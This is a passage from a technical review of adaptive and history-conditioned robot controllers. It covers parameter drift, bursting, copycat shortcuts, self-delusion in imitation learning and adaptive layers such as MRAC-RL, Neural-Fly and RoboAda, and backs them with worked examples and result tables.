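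Time scales matter here as they did for the MIT rule. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in many small steps, usually finishes refining before the plant has moved much. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) examines the case where the robot acts before the refinement is complete. The two processes then run at the same time and affect each other, and the stability of the loop depends on how much the training demonstrations vary. RAPTOR's slow vertical oscillations suggest that a delay left out of training can have a similar effect on a history-conditioned controller.

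### What a window retains when the plant is quiet

A classical adaptive controller's parameter estimates can drift when the plant's signals barely change, because the data then do little to constrain them. A network trained on many plants can fall back on what it learned in training. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) treats training a history-dependent policy on a set of possible models as a Bayesian problem. The policy should start with a probability for each model and revise these probabilities as measurements arrive.

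The following calculation applies this idea to a single unknown gain. It is an idealised model of a network, and no experiment has shown that RAPTOR or LocoFormer works this way. The plant responds to an input u with

z = bu + noise

where b is the gain and the noise has a variance of 0.01. The gains in training averaged 1 with a variance of 1, so the estimator starts from 1 with a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 1. After 50 steps, its estimate is

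b̂ = (1 + Σuz/0.01) / (1 + Σu²/0.01)

The sum in the denominator is the weight of the data, and the 1 beside it is the weight of the training average. Let the true gain be 0.5, and suppose that something outside the estimator sets the size of the inputs:

| Squared input at each step | Weight of the data | Average estimate | Typical scatter due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 200 | 0.502 | 0.07 |
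| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.47 |
| 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.07 |

The estimate is close to the truth when inputs are strong and returns to the training average as they weaken. Its scatter is largest at intermediate input sizes, where the data are poor but still affect the estimate, and never exceeds 0.5. During quiet operation, the estimator therefore loses its information about the plant, whereas a classical estimate without leakage could drift anywhere along its line.

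The training average thus plays the part of the value to which leakage pulls a parameter. Leakage can cause a burst, and so can this return. Let the estimate now drive a controller u = −y/b̂ on the plant

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + buₙ

so that each deviation is 1 − b/b̂ times the previous one. If the true gain is 0.5 and the estimate has returned to 1, this factor is 0.5. Control is slower than it could be, but safe. If the true gain is 2.5, the factor is −1.5 and the loop is unstable. In this example, the return is dangerous whenever the true gain is more than twice the training average.

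Suppose the plant with a gain of 2.5 has been quiet for a long time and has almost no noise, but the estimator still assumes the noise level from training. A disturbance of 0.01 then grows to 0.042 in five steps, changing sign at each step. By then, the inputs have raised the gain estimate above 1.25, where the loop becomes stable, and the oscillation dies away. About 50 steps later, those informative inputs leave the window, the estimate falls back to 1, and the next disturbance starts another oscillation. A disturbance a thousand times smaller takes about 17 steps longer to reach nearly the same size.

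Unlike Anderson's bursts, which depend on where noise happens to push the estimates, these depend only on the training average and the plant, so a test can reproduce them by leaving the plant quiet for longer than the window and then disturbing it. The plant has to be quieter than the ones in training, because with noise as large as the estimator assumes, the controller's own corrections would keep the estimate near 2.35 and the burst would not occur.

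A well-trained network may avoid the problem by being cautious. Åström's one-step formula, u = −my/(m² + s²), makes the action smaller when the estimate m is more uncertain, where s is the uncertainty. After a long quiet period, m and s are both 1 and the action is −0.5y. On the plant with a gain of 2.5, this action multiplies y by −0.25, so the disturbance fades. But training rewards this caution only if its runs include a disturbance after a quiet period long enough for the memory to empty, and RAPTOR's training flights lasted five seconds.

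### Hidden states that settle into cycles

The best direct evidence on whether trained hidden states wander comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained recurrent policies on two kinds of task: navigating a 10-by-10 maze while seeing only the nearest cells, and playing simple computer games from the Procgen collection. The policies included plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer design with a mostly linear memory. Some learned by reinforcement learning and others by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that work.

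In each test, a policy attempted the same maze or game level several times. Each new attempt returned the player to the start but kept the policy's hidden state. After a few attempts, the policy repeated a successful route and its hidden state settled into a cycle, ending each one within about 0.00001 of where it began. This limit cycle reflects the repetition of a good route, although engineers often use the term for an unwanted oscillation.

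Li and colleagues then added random numbers to the hidden state in the middle of a run. In most mazes and games, the state soon returned to its earlier cycle. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it took much longer, and only some runs visibly settled. These two games contain enemies, projectiles or fish that move independently of the player, so the policy has to keep reacting to new situations and its observations repeat less regularly.

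A second test compared pairs of runs that differed by a tiny disturbance. If δₙ is the distance between them at step n, the test averages

log(δₙ₊₁/δₙ)

over 1,000 steps. A negative average means that the runs converge, a positive one that they separate. An average of −0.01, for example, would shrink a difference about 22,000-fold over the whole test. The trained policies that Li and colleagues measured had mostly negative values, and random networks had positive ones. An adaptive law without excitation would give zero in the undetermined direction, because a difference between two copies of the parameter would neither grow nor fade. The negative values are therefore evidence against slow drift, at least in these tasks.

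A controller's memory can converge and still be wrong. Li and colleagues replayed one recorded sequence of observations to a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states. Many settled into "ghost orbits", stable cycles that produced the wrong actions. Only certain clusters of states produced the actions that had led to the recorded observations. The experiment shows that a network's memory can stay wrong for as long as its inputs allow. In a real run, however, the wrong actions would change the next observations, so a ghost orbit could not continue unchanged.

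Li and colleagues also prove that a contracting memory driven by a repeating input settles into a single cycle. They assume the input is given, but in a control loop it depends on the controller's own actions. The repetition in their experiments came from the resets, and they note that policies in continuous tasks may behave differently, perhaps settling at fixed points or becoming chaotic. A drone that hovers for an hour has no resets, and it has motor lags that are absent in a maze. We would learn much more about bursting by repeating the paired-run test on such a drone, with realistic delays and long quiet periods.

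### Plants outside the training range

Given enough data, the estimator in the table could have reached any gain, because its starting probabilities ruled none out. A network, however, is trained on a limited range of gains. Suppose that range is 0.5 to 1.5, and that the network behaves like an ideal Bayesian estimator for it. If the true gain is 2.5, then 50 steps of data with a squared input of 0.04 favour 1.5 over 1.4 by more than a billion to one. The estimate settles at 1.5, the closest gain in the training range, and more data concentrate the probability there further.

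With an estimate of 1.5, the deviation factor is −0.67, so the loop oscillates but settles. If the true gain is 3.5, the factor is −1.33 and each swing is a third larger than the last. In Anderson's example, a burst ends because the oscillation produces the data needed to correct the estimates. The oscillation here also produces excellent data, but none of the values available to the estimator is correct.

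Projection in an adaptive law can fail in a similar way when the true parameter lies outside the permitted region. But an engineer can inspect that region and watch for estimates that stay at its edge, whereas the corresponding boundary in a network is encoded across its weights and may be unknown.

Real networks are not exact Bayesian estimators and may extrapolate somewhat. RAPTOR's flight with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 fits the general pattern, since the drone stayed stable but kept a large height error. A longer history may not help much. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that had to adapt to unfamiliar partners rather than unfamiliar plants. On one difficult layout, one method scored −7.9 with 500 steps of history and −8.8 with 2,000. Another improved from −15.9 to −8.7 over the same range, but histories of 5,000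 and 10,000 steps added little.

### Copying the last action

History-conditioned policies that learn from recordings can also fail on a familiar plant. The earlier expert controls yₙ₊₁ = 1.2yₙ + uₙ with uₙ = −0.7yₙ, so both the deviation and the action halve at each step. Without noise, two rules therefore fit the recordings exactly: "apply −0.7 times the measurement" and "apply half the last action". The second rule ignores the measurement, so the deviation caused by any new disturbance grows by 20 per cent per step. A policy that mixes the two rules is unstable if more than five sixths of its action comes from the second rule.

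Neither the training error nor the error on held-out recordings can reveal this, because both errors are zero under either rule. The expert's feedback causes the ambiguity by making each action predictable from the one before. Recordings with random disturbances would distinguish the rules, much as persistent excitation makes it possible to distinguish a plant's parameters.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes this failure in a large robot-arm policy. The policy receives several blocks of history, each containing images, joint positions and a sequence of actions, and is meant to learn from them how the current robot behaves. When training always supplied the most recent blocks, the network could do well by copying the last sequence of actions. Its training error was low, but the robot often failed its tasks. The Qwen team therefore trained the policy with history from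 a random point in the same recording, which is a poor guide to the next action but still shows how the robot generally behaves. When deployed, the policy receives its most recent history again.

Roboticists call this the "copycat" problem, but policies can also learn other shortcuts. *BPP* (2026), which proposes giving a robot only selected frames from its past, points out that long image sequences contain irrelevant patterns that a policy can exploit even when it never receives its past actions. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that longer histories lowered prediction error on both training and held-out recordings but also lowered the success rate on the task. The comparison comes from a single training run, so its details may be noisy, but it shows why prediction error is a poor substitute for a closed-loop test.

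Some modern policies have the opposite problem. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous action alone. In three simulated tasks, older policies, which predict a single best action, produced more predictable actions than the expert, as expected from copying. The actions of diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable. They then trained diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, which on average tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. Copying is therefore a risk of certain training methods, and removing past actions from the history can also do harm.

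### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A policy can also draw false conclusions about the plant from its own recent actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without access to that knowledge, learns to predict that the opened box always contains the prize, which is correct when the expert chooses. If the model then picks a box at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize.

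In general, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. For the expert's actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is evidence about θ because the expert knew θ. When the model chooses the action without knowing θ, this factor must be dropped because the choice is no longer evidence, although the action's consequences still are.

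Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a game that has five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An imperfect expert, who knows the best lever, chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitates this expert, pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that lever 3, rather than lever 1, is the best by three. But if the model counts its own choice as evidence, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double, and the model becomes more confident in lever 3 after losing with it.

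In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that mistakenly treated its own choices as evidence mostly repeated a wrong lever. When it didn't treat them as evidence, it ended up mostly choosing the best lever in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the wrong choice can persist.

A robot carrying a load could make the same mistake. Suppose the expert knew each object's weight and moved heavy ones slowly. A network that happens to start slowly could take its own slow movement as a sign that the object is heavy, and keep moving slowly even if the object is an empty cup. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts a small effect when most of the evidence comes from the plant's response, and a large one when most of it comes from the expert's choices. A drone's acceleration after a motor command reveals a lot about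 its motors, so drones should be less susceptible than an arm that moves an object slowly and smoothly.

Engineers have long known of a related difficulty, which is that data collected under a fixed controller can't always identify the plant. Suppose a plant follows yₙ₊₁ = ayₙ + buₙ and a fixed controller applies uₙ = −0.5yₙ. Then yₙ₊₁ = (a − 0.5b)yₙ. A plant with a = 1 and b = 1 gives a coefficient of 0.5, and so does one with a = 0.5 and b = 0, on which the controller has no effect. No amount of data from this loop can distinguish the two plants. To tell them apart, an engineer has to add a test signal or change the controller's gain for a while.

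In both cases, feedback links the actions to something the learner is trying to estimate. The classical estimator lacks the information to choose between the two plants, so it can remain undecided, with either answer consistent with the data. The deluded imitator treats its own actions as evidence when they provide none, so it can become certain of an answer that its observations contradict. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers normally avoid this error because they treat the action as a known input instead of a random event to be explained. The error arises when a model learns to predict actions and observations in the same way and then generates the actions itself.

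One remedy is to let the learner act during training while the expert, who knows the hidden fact, supplies the correct action at each step. The learner's own actions are then no longer a reliable sign of what the expert knew. RAPTOR's second training stage works this way, so it protects against the learner mistaking its own actions for evidence about the hidden fact, as well as against compounding errors.

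The model may not need an expert if it can practise. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who has private information and always makes a profit. A model trained only on the trades, without that information, predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. If it is retrained on its own trades and their results, its data also includes losses. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind removes the delusion, and confirm the benefit in simple games.

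The problem is harder to fix with recordings alone, because they do not show what would have happened on the same plant after a different action. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem whose solution requires assumptions about the hidden fact. Several later methods assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, as a robot's mass would. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also allows it to change during the run and to be only partly known to the expert, which is closer to the case of a motor that heats up as it works.

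### Histories longer than those in training

A network with fixed weights can work well at first and then fail simply because its history has become longer than any in training. If this happened in a controller, an operator would see a long period of good behaviour followed by a failure, as in classical drift.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer an explanation based on language models. They studied Mamba-2 and similar networks, whose memories follow a rule of the form

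hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Unlike a GRU's memory, this one does not saturate. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the spread of the hidden state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Models that failed on long texts also depended too heavily on their first tokens.

The original model failed on long texts because it had never trained on the hidden states it reached there, not because those states were large. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly continued the training, starting each text with the hidden state left by a different text. The retrained model worked on long texts, even though its hidden state was larger than before at almost every position. For some models, 500 extra training steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, extended the usable length from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

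These results come from language models, but the controller that Feldkamp and Puskorius trained also needed random starting memories to stabilise its chaotic plant reliably. As a precaution, a drone's training flights could start with memories from earlier flights. This would take little extra work and would expose the network to the states it reaches after minutes in the air.

The safe length differs between designs. *Memo* (2025) trained simulated agents to find objects in buildings. An agent that condensed its past into short summaries maintained its performance up to about 1.5 times its training length, then declined slightly. A transformer with access to its full history maintained its performance up to at least twice the training length, but its best success rate was lower.

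A long history can also be out of date. If the plant changes, a 50-step window mixes old and new data until the last old reading drops out. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can learn to discard old data and, in effect, start again. Over T rounds with J periods of constant conditions, the reward it loses compared with always making the best choice grows no faster than √(JT), ignoring constants, logarithms and training error. With 10,000 rounds and four periods, √(JT) is 200, or 0.02 per round. Their experiments used choices similar to Ortega's levers, where a poor decision loses some reward but cannot make a plant unstable.

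An engineer could also clear the memory at fixed intervals, so that the history never exceeds its training length. The controller would then have to identify the plant again after each reset. If the plant is quiet then, the measurements contain little information about it, and the controller treats it as an average plant until the next disturbance.

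## What happens when an adaptive law corrects a frozen policy?

A history-conditioned controller stores what it has inferred about the plant in a hidden state that engineers can only partly interpret. An adaptive layer stores this information in a few parameters, often ones with a physical meaning, such as the strength of a motor. The frozen policy determines the intended motion, and the layer adjusts the commands so that the actual plant produces that motion. For example, if the policy plans a movement of 2 centimetres and a worn joint moves only 1, the layer can double the next command.

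Frozen policies corrected by an adaptive law are the learned controllers closest to classical adaptive control. They have a measurable error, few parameters and an update that can run for as long as the machine does, and together these features can also cause parameter drift.

### A policy that controls only a simulation

In one design, *MRAC-RL* (Guha and Annaswamy, 2020), the trained policy controls only a simulation that runs alongside the real plant. The simulation serves as the reference model, and an adaptive law makes the plant follow it. The policy therefore deals only with the dynamics it was trained on, and the adaptive law has to handle any difference between the simulation and the plant.

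A scalar version shows how this works. The simulated plant obeys dxᵣ/dt = uᵣ, where the policy chooses uᵣ. The real actuator has half the expected strength, and a constant disturbance d pushes on the plant:

dx/dt = 0.5u + d

With e = x − xᵣ as the error, the layer applies

u = k(uᵣ − e),  dk/dt = −(uᵣ − e)e

The correct gain is k = 2. The function V = ½e² + ¼(k − 2)² changes at the rate −e² + de. Without a disturbance, V never increases, and the error goes to zero as long as the simulated signals stay bounded. Guha and Annaswamy (2021) prove this for a class of nonlinear plants in *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL*.

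With a disturbance, the proof fails for small errors, just as it did for the drifting gain. The two cases are most alike when the policy has finished its task and holds still, because uᵣ is then zero and the adaptive law becomes the same as before, dk/dt = e². The error settles near 2d/k, and the gain follows k³ ≈ 8 + 12d²t. If the actuator has two hidden lags of 0.1 seconds, the loop is stable only for gains below 40. A disturbance of 1 raises the gain to 40 in about 89 minutes, and a disturbance of 0.1 does so in about six days. The policy can't prevent this because its simulation has no disturbance.

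If the policy keeps the plant moving, the gain can settle instead of drifting. With the same disturbance of 1 and a slow sinusoidal command of amplitude 1, it settles near 6 because the varying command provides information that can also lower the gain. So whether the layer drifts depends partly on the task.

### What the guarantees assume

*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) extends the design to plants with several inputs. It proves that all signals stay bounded from any starting state and that the plant converges to the simulation. The proof requires measurements of the full state and a policy that keeps the simulated plant within bounds. It allows for damage that weakens the actuators, but not damage that reverses them. The unknown forces must be weighted sums of known functions, and they must act through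 the same channels as the controls. A side wind on a quadrotor, for example, violates the last condition because the motors cannot push the quadrotor directly sideways.

This theorem leaves out disturbances and hidden lags. A second theorem allows a bounded disturbance and adds a term to the adaptive law that works like leakage. The remaining error then depends on the larger of the disturbance and the size of the unknown parameters, so the theorem no longer guarantees zero error even when the disturbance is zero. Annaswamy and colleagues leave modelling errors that depend on the plant's state, such as those caused by hidden lags, to future work.

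Actuator limits weaken the guarantee further. When a motor is already at full power, an adaptive law can respond to the missing thrust as if the motor were weak and raise the gain. Annaswamy and colleagues' law subtracts its estimate of the error caused by the limit, but if the plant is unstable by itself, their guarantee covers only starting points within a bounded region. They also prove, for single-input plants only, that the parameters converge to their true values under persistent excitation, which rules out bursting.

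They tested the design on a simulated drone that had ten seconds to land on a moving platform. In some runs, one of its four propellers suddenly lost part of its thrust:

| Thrust lost | Policy alone (%) | Meta-learned policy (%) | Policy with adaptive layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| 10% | 74 | 78 | 88 |
| 25% | 34 | 41 | 73 |
| 50% | 14 | 8 | 54 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The meta-learned policy had been trained to adapt to changes of up to 25 per cent in mass, length and inertia. On those changes it did better than the adaptive layer, landing 88 per cent of the time against 82 per cent. It had not been trained with a damaged propeller. The adaptive law needed no such training because its equations already accounted for that kind of damage. These runs had no measurement noise, the usual source of trouble for an adaptive law.

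Because the simulated drone is healthy, making a damaged drone follow the simulation may not be the best plan. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) also objects that an engineer with a model good enough to train the policy could use that model to design a stabilising controller directly. It therefore reverses the roles, using a conventional controller for the normal aircraft and a learned policy for the correction. Annaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that a learned policy can still be worthwhile as the main controller when the goal is complicated. Adaptive control alone landed the drone from fewer starting positions than adaptive control combined with a learned policy, and its cost function was 115 per cent above the best achievable value, compared with 40 per cent for the combination.

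### Changing the policy along with the estimate

Sometimes correcting the commands is not enough because the plan itself is wrong. In a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. It can drive straight up a gentle slope, but on a steep one it must rock back and forth to gain speed. Lopez and Slotine (2021), in *Adaptive Variants of Optimal Feedback Policies*, computed a policy in advance for each of several slopes, along with a value function V that gives the total remaining cost. While the car drives, an adaptive law estimates the slope, and the car uses the policy for the current estimate.

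For a fixed and correct estimate, V falls as the car approaches the top, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function. But a new estimate changes V and may raise it at the car's current position. If this happens often enough, the changing estimates could destabilise the car, even though each policy could control it on the slope it was designed for. Lopez and Slotine therefore multiply the learning rate by a factor v and adjust v so that a change of estimate leaves v(V + η) constant, where η is a fixed positive number. If a new estimate raises V + η by 10 per cent, v falls by about 9 per cent and learning slows. If a new estimate lowers V, learning speeds up.

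A car that kept the policy for the gentlest slope never reached the top of the steepest one. With the basic adaptive law, it reached the top with a cost of 42.7. A version of the law that also learned from the difference between predicted and actual motion reduced the cost to 13.7, close to the 12.1 of a car that knew the slope from the start.

The drawback is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. With ten values for each unknown, one unknown requires ten policies and six require a million. The proof also assumes no disturbance. In the experiment, the adaptive law kept its estimates within a fixed range, much as projection does.

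When calculating where the plant could end up, *Planning to Learn* also accounts for how much the parameter estimates will improve. The 2026 paper includes a flight test in which a Crazyflie drone stabilised itself after starting with a wrong parameter estimate.

### Learned features with online coefficients

The proofs assume that the engineer knows which functions make up the unknown forces. In strong wind, those functions are hard to write down, so *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) learns them from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds. A network φ computes features from the drone's motion, and the wind's force is approximately φa, where the coefficients a differ for each wind. After training, φ stays fixed and only the coefficients change in flight. A conventional controller tracks a given flight path, and the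 frozen network supplies the features for the correction rather than acting as a policy.

A drone leans into the wind, so during training the network φ could learn to infer the wind from the drone's angle and build the wind's effect into the features. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from φ, and trained φ to make that prediction as hard as possible. This moved the information about the wind into the coefficients, which the adaptive law can change.

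The law has three parts:

da/dt = −λa − Pφᵀ(φa − y)/R + Pφᵀs

The first term is leakage, the second corrects the difference between the predicted force φa and the measured force y, and the third responds to the tracking error s. P sets the speed of adaptation automatically, and R reflects the measurement noise. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks to a limit that grows with the error in the features, the noise, the speed at which the wind changes, and λ times the size of a. Leakage causes the λ contribution to this limit, but it also lets the guarantee hold without persistent excitation.

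In a steady wind of 12.1 metres per second, twice the highest speed in training, the average position error was 21.6 centimetres with an ordinary integral term, 11.2 with the adaptive law and constant features, and 8.7 with the adaptive law and learned features. When the wind varied, the errors were 28.2, 12.1 and 6.9 centimetres. Most of the improvement thus came from adaptation, although the learned features helped more in varying wind than in steady wind. Features learned on another drone worked nearly as well.

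Fixed features limit what the coefficients can correct. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) addresses this limit with a method that also adjusts the features during flight. The method can adapt to a wider range of disturbances, but more of the controller changes while it is in use.

### Several models at once

*Multiple-model adaptive control* runs several models in parallel, rather than continuously adjusting one, and gives more weight to those that predict the plant's response well. Suppose one model predicts that a command of 1 will move a joint by 1, and another predicts 0.5. If the joint moves by 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the odds of the second model over the first rise by a factor of about 6.5. Three such readings raise them by a factor of about 280. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper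 by Magill on estimation, and a group that included Michael Athans applied it to an F-8C aircraft in 1977.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, use this kind of adaptation to correct the commands of large robot-arm policies. Such a policy plans a chunk of commands from camera images, 16 steps long in most of their tests, but the images cannot show that an object is heavy or a joint is weak. The researchers assume that the plan is usually still right and only the commands need correcting.

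After each chunk, a network trained on the original robot looks at the movement that took place and calculates which command the original robot would have needed for it. If the arm moved only half as far as it should have, this label, ν, is half the command x that the arm received. Every step therefore provides a training example without any reward or human help. For each direction of movement, RoboAda compares three hypotheses:

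Unchanged: ν = x
Scaled and shifted: ν = ax + b
State-dependent: ν = ax + b + wᵀψ

Here ψ is a list of eight learned features of the robot's state. These features can represent a load that appears only when the gripper closes. RoboAda fits a, b and w by least squares. Older labels gradually lose influence, and a prior pulls the fit towards the original robot.

Each hypothesis has to predict the new labels before it may learn from them. Its score L then changes by

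L ← 0.6L + 0.25 × (sum of the log-probabilities it gave to the labels in the chunk)

and its weight is proportional to e^L. Suppose one hypothesis gives every label twice the probability that another does. The odds in its favour are 16 to 1 after the first chunk, but they can never exceed 1,024 to 1. If the robot then changes and the advantage reverses, the odds fall to 4 to 1 after one chunk and 1 to 7 after two. Without the factors 0.6 and 0.25, a lead built up over twenty chunks would take another twenty to undo.

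To carry out a planned step p, RoboAda sends the command

x = Σπ[a(p − b) − c] / Σπ(a² + v)

where the sums run over the hypotheses, π is a hypothesis's weight, v is the variance of its estimated gain, and c is the covariance of gain and offset. The unchanged hypothesis has a = 1 and b = v = c = 0. If it has a weight of 0.2 and a hypothesis with a = 0.5 has the other 0.8, the command is 1.5p. If the estimate of 0.5 is itself uncertain, with a variance of 0.25, the command is just p. Åström's cautious controller divides by m² + s² for the same reason. RoboAda also keeps the denominator at 0.09 or above, so apart from offsets it never multiplies a planned command by more than about 3.3.

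### How much the correction helps

Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated eleven hidden changes, including weaker commands, a softer controller, a delay of six steps, constant offsets, a load of 35 newtons and weakened joints. They also recreated the joint faults that Lee and colleagues had designed, and made objects 100 times heavier without changing their appearance. That sounds extreme, but the median object in this simulator weighs only 23 grams, so the heavy version weighs 2.3 kilograms. The table gives success rates in per cent, without and with RoboAda:

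| Policy | Eleven changes | Joint faults | Heavy objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1 → 73.2 | 38.3 → 75.3 | 58.0 → 76.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5 → 51.9 | 25.7 → 46.8 | 55.3 → 64.5 |
| π0 | 28.8 → 55.7 | 38.3 → 61.3 | 60.3 → 73.8 |
| π0.5 | 35.0 → 71.2 | 45.7 → 75.7 | 63.0 → 72.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8 → 62.3 | 33.7 → 66.3 | 58.5 → 75.0 |
| Average | 27.8 → 62.9 | 36.3 → 65.1 | 59.0 → 72.4 |

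The settings were the same for all five policies. When commands were too weak by a constant factor, the estimated gain reached the true value within four to six chunks. When the change was only a gain, an offset or a delay, RoboAda recovered 91 per cent of what a controller that knew the change exactly could recover. On a simulated two-armed robot whose joint targets were slightly off, success rose from 24.9 to 78.8 per cent.

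These results support the assumption that the plan is often right and the execution wrong. But RoboAda cannot correct a plan, so most policies still failed more than half the time when an object or its container moved during the task in addition to a physical change.

### When there is nothing to correct

An adaptive layer can also do harm on a healthy robot. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested seven other adaptation methods with Cosmos Policy, all using the same labels:

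| Method | What changes during operation | With physical changes (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Nothing | 33.0 | 95.0 |
| RoboAda | Three hypotheses and their weights | 69.6 | 95.0 |
| GrBAL | A network, by one gradient step per chunk | 52.3 | 81.3 |
| ALRA | A gain and an offset, by gradient descent | 46.8 | 95.0 |
| JEPA-TTT | A network, trained on all labels so far | 45.5 | 86.3 |
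| RMA-style | Only the history given to a fixed network | 44.8 | 90.0 |
| Sandwich-Residuals | Corrections to a network's inputs and outputs | 42.5 | 87.5 |
| AdaJEPA | The last layer of a network | 39.8 | 93.8 |
| TTT layer | A linear layer, by one gradient step per chunk | 30.2 | 47.5 |

GrBAL was the best of the seven when the physics changed, but on a healthy robot it turned about one success in seven into a failure. The TTT layer halved the success rate. Gradient descent alone does not explain the harm, because ALRA also uses it and did no harm. ALRA adjusts only a gain and an offset, so it is less able to fit noise.

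Zhang, Jin and colleagues wrote all these versions themselves, and the original methods were not designed for policies that plan in chunks, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the drop in success on a healthy robot. That drop also appeared in a second set of trials, where GrBAL succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time and the frozen policy 97.5 per cent. However, GrBAL did better than RoboAda when friction and gravity errors occurred together, succeeding 62.5 per cent of the time compared with 55.0 per cent.

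The clearest evidence on noise comes from running RoboAda's hypotheses one at a time:

| Condition | Frozen (%) | Scaled and shifted only (%) | State-dependent only (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven physical changes | 26.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Constant errors in the commands | 72.7 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Random errors that average to zero | 58.9 | 50.9 | 31.2 | 62.8 |
| A single push | 44.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 61.0 |

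The most flexible hypothesis does as well as the full method when the robot has really changed, but it cuts success nearly in half when the errors are random.

A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose there is no constant offset to correct, only random errors of typical size σ in each of the 16 steps in a chunk. An adapter that estimates an offset from the 16 labels will typically be wrong by only σ/4. It then subtracts this estimate from all 16 commands in the next chunk, which moves the arm about 4σ off course. The random errors in that chunk partly cancel, and their sum is also about 4σ, so the correction doubles the variance of the arm's final position. A model with more parameters fits the noise more closely. If fitted to 16 labels alone, the ten-parameter state-dependent hypothesis would pass on about ten times as much of the noise variance as a single offset. In practice,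 older labels and the prior reduce this.

The unchanged hypothesis has no parameters, so it cannot fit noise. A model that fitted random errors predicts the next ones worse than a model that ignored them, so fitting them gives it no advantage in the scores. Under random errors the weights stay roughly equal, which weakens the false correction without removing it. After a real change, the unchanged hypothesis predicts badly chunk after chunk and soon loses its weight. A classical dead zone also stops adaptation when there is little to correct, but the engineer has to choose its threshold in advance, whereas RoboAda's effective threshold depends on how well the hypotheses predict.

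The method still needs varied commands to tell a weak motor from a steady load. Suppose the arm holds still against a load with a constant command of 0.2, so the label is zero. Every gain a and offset b with 0.2a + b = 0 then fits. These pairs form a line, as in Anderson's bursting example, and a classical estimator could drift along it. RoboAda's prior instead favours the point on the line nearest to the original robot, which is about (0.96, −0.19) if it weights both parameters equally. If the true values are (0.5, −0.1), the next planned movement of 1 produces an actual movement of about 0.52, and the new data then correct the estimate.

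Falling back on the original robot is fairly safe when the real one has become weaker. But as with the history-conditioned network, it could start a burst if a new controller made the arm respond 2.5 times as strongly. None of the eleven changes increases the gain, so the experiments don't cover this case. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that RoboAda has no closed-loop stability guarantee and that they have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

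### Learning the correction from reward

*Warp* (Hirschowitz and Ramos, 2026) also leaves the policy frozen and transforms its output, but it trains the transformation on how well the task went. It passes each component of the action through a smooth, increasing curve whose shape depends on the situation. The curve starts training as a straight line that leaves the action unchanged. It can learn, for instance, to stretch small movements and compress large ones, whereas a gain and an offset scale and shift all movements by the same amount. Like Annaswamy and colleagues' law, Warp could not correct for a motor wired backwards, because an increasing curve cannot reverse a command.

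Learning from reward can correct problems that don't show in the relation between command and movement, such as a peg that catches on the edge of a hole. But reward arrives slowly, and learning from it takes many attempts. In simulation, Warp trained for two million steps per task. With evolution strategies, it recovered 88 per cent of the reward lost to changed physics, compared with 34 per cent for a correction made of a gain and an offset. With PPO, this advantage disappeared on two of the four tasks, so it depends on the training method as well as the form of the correction.

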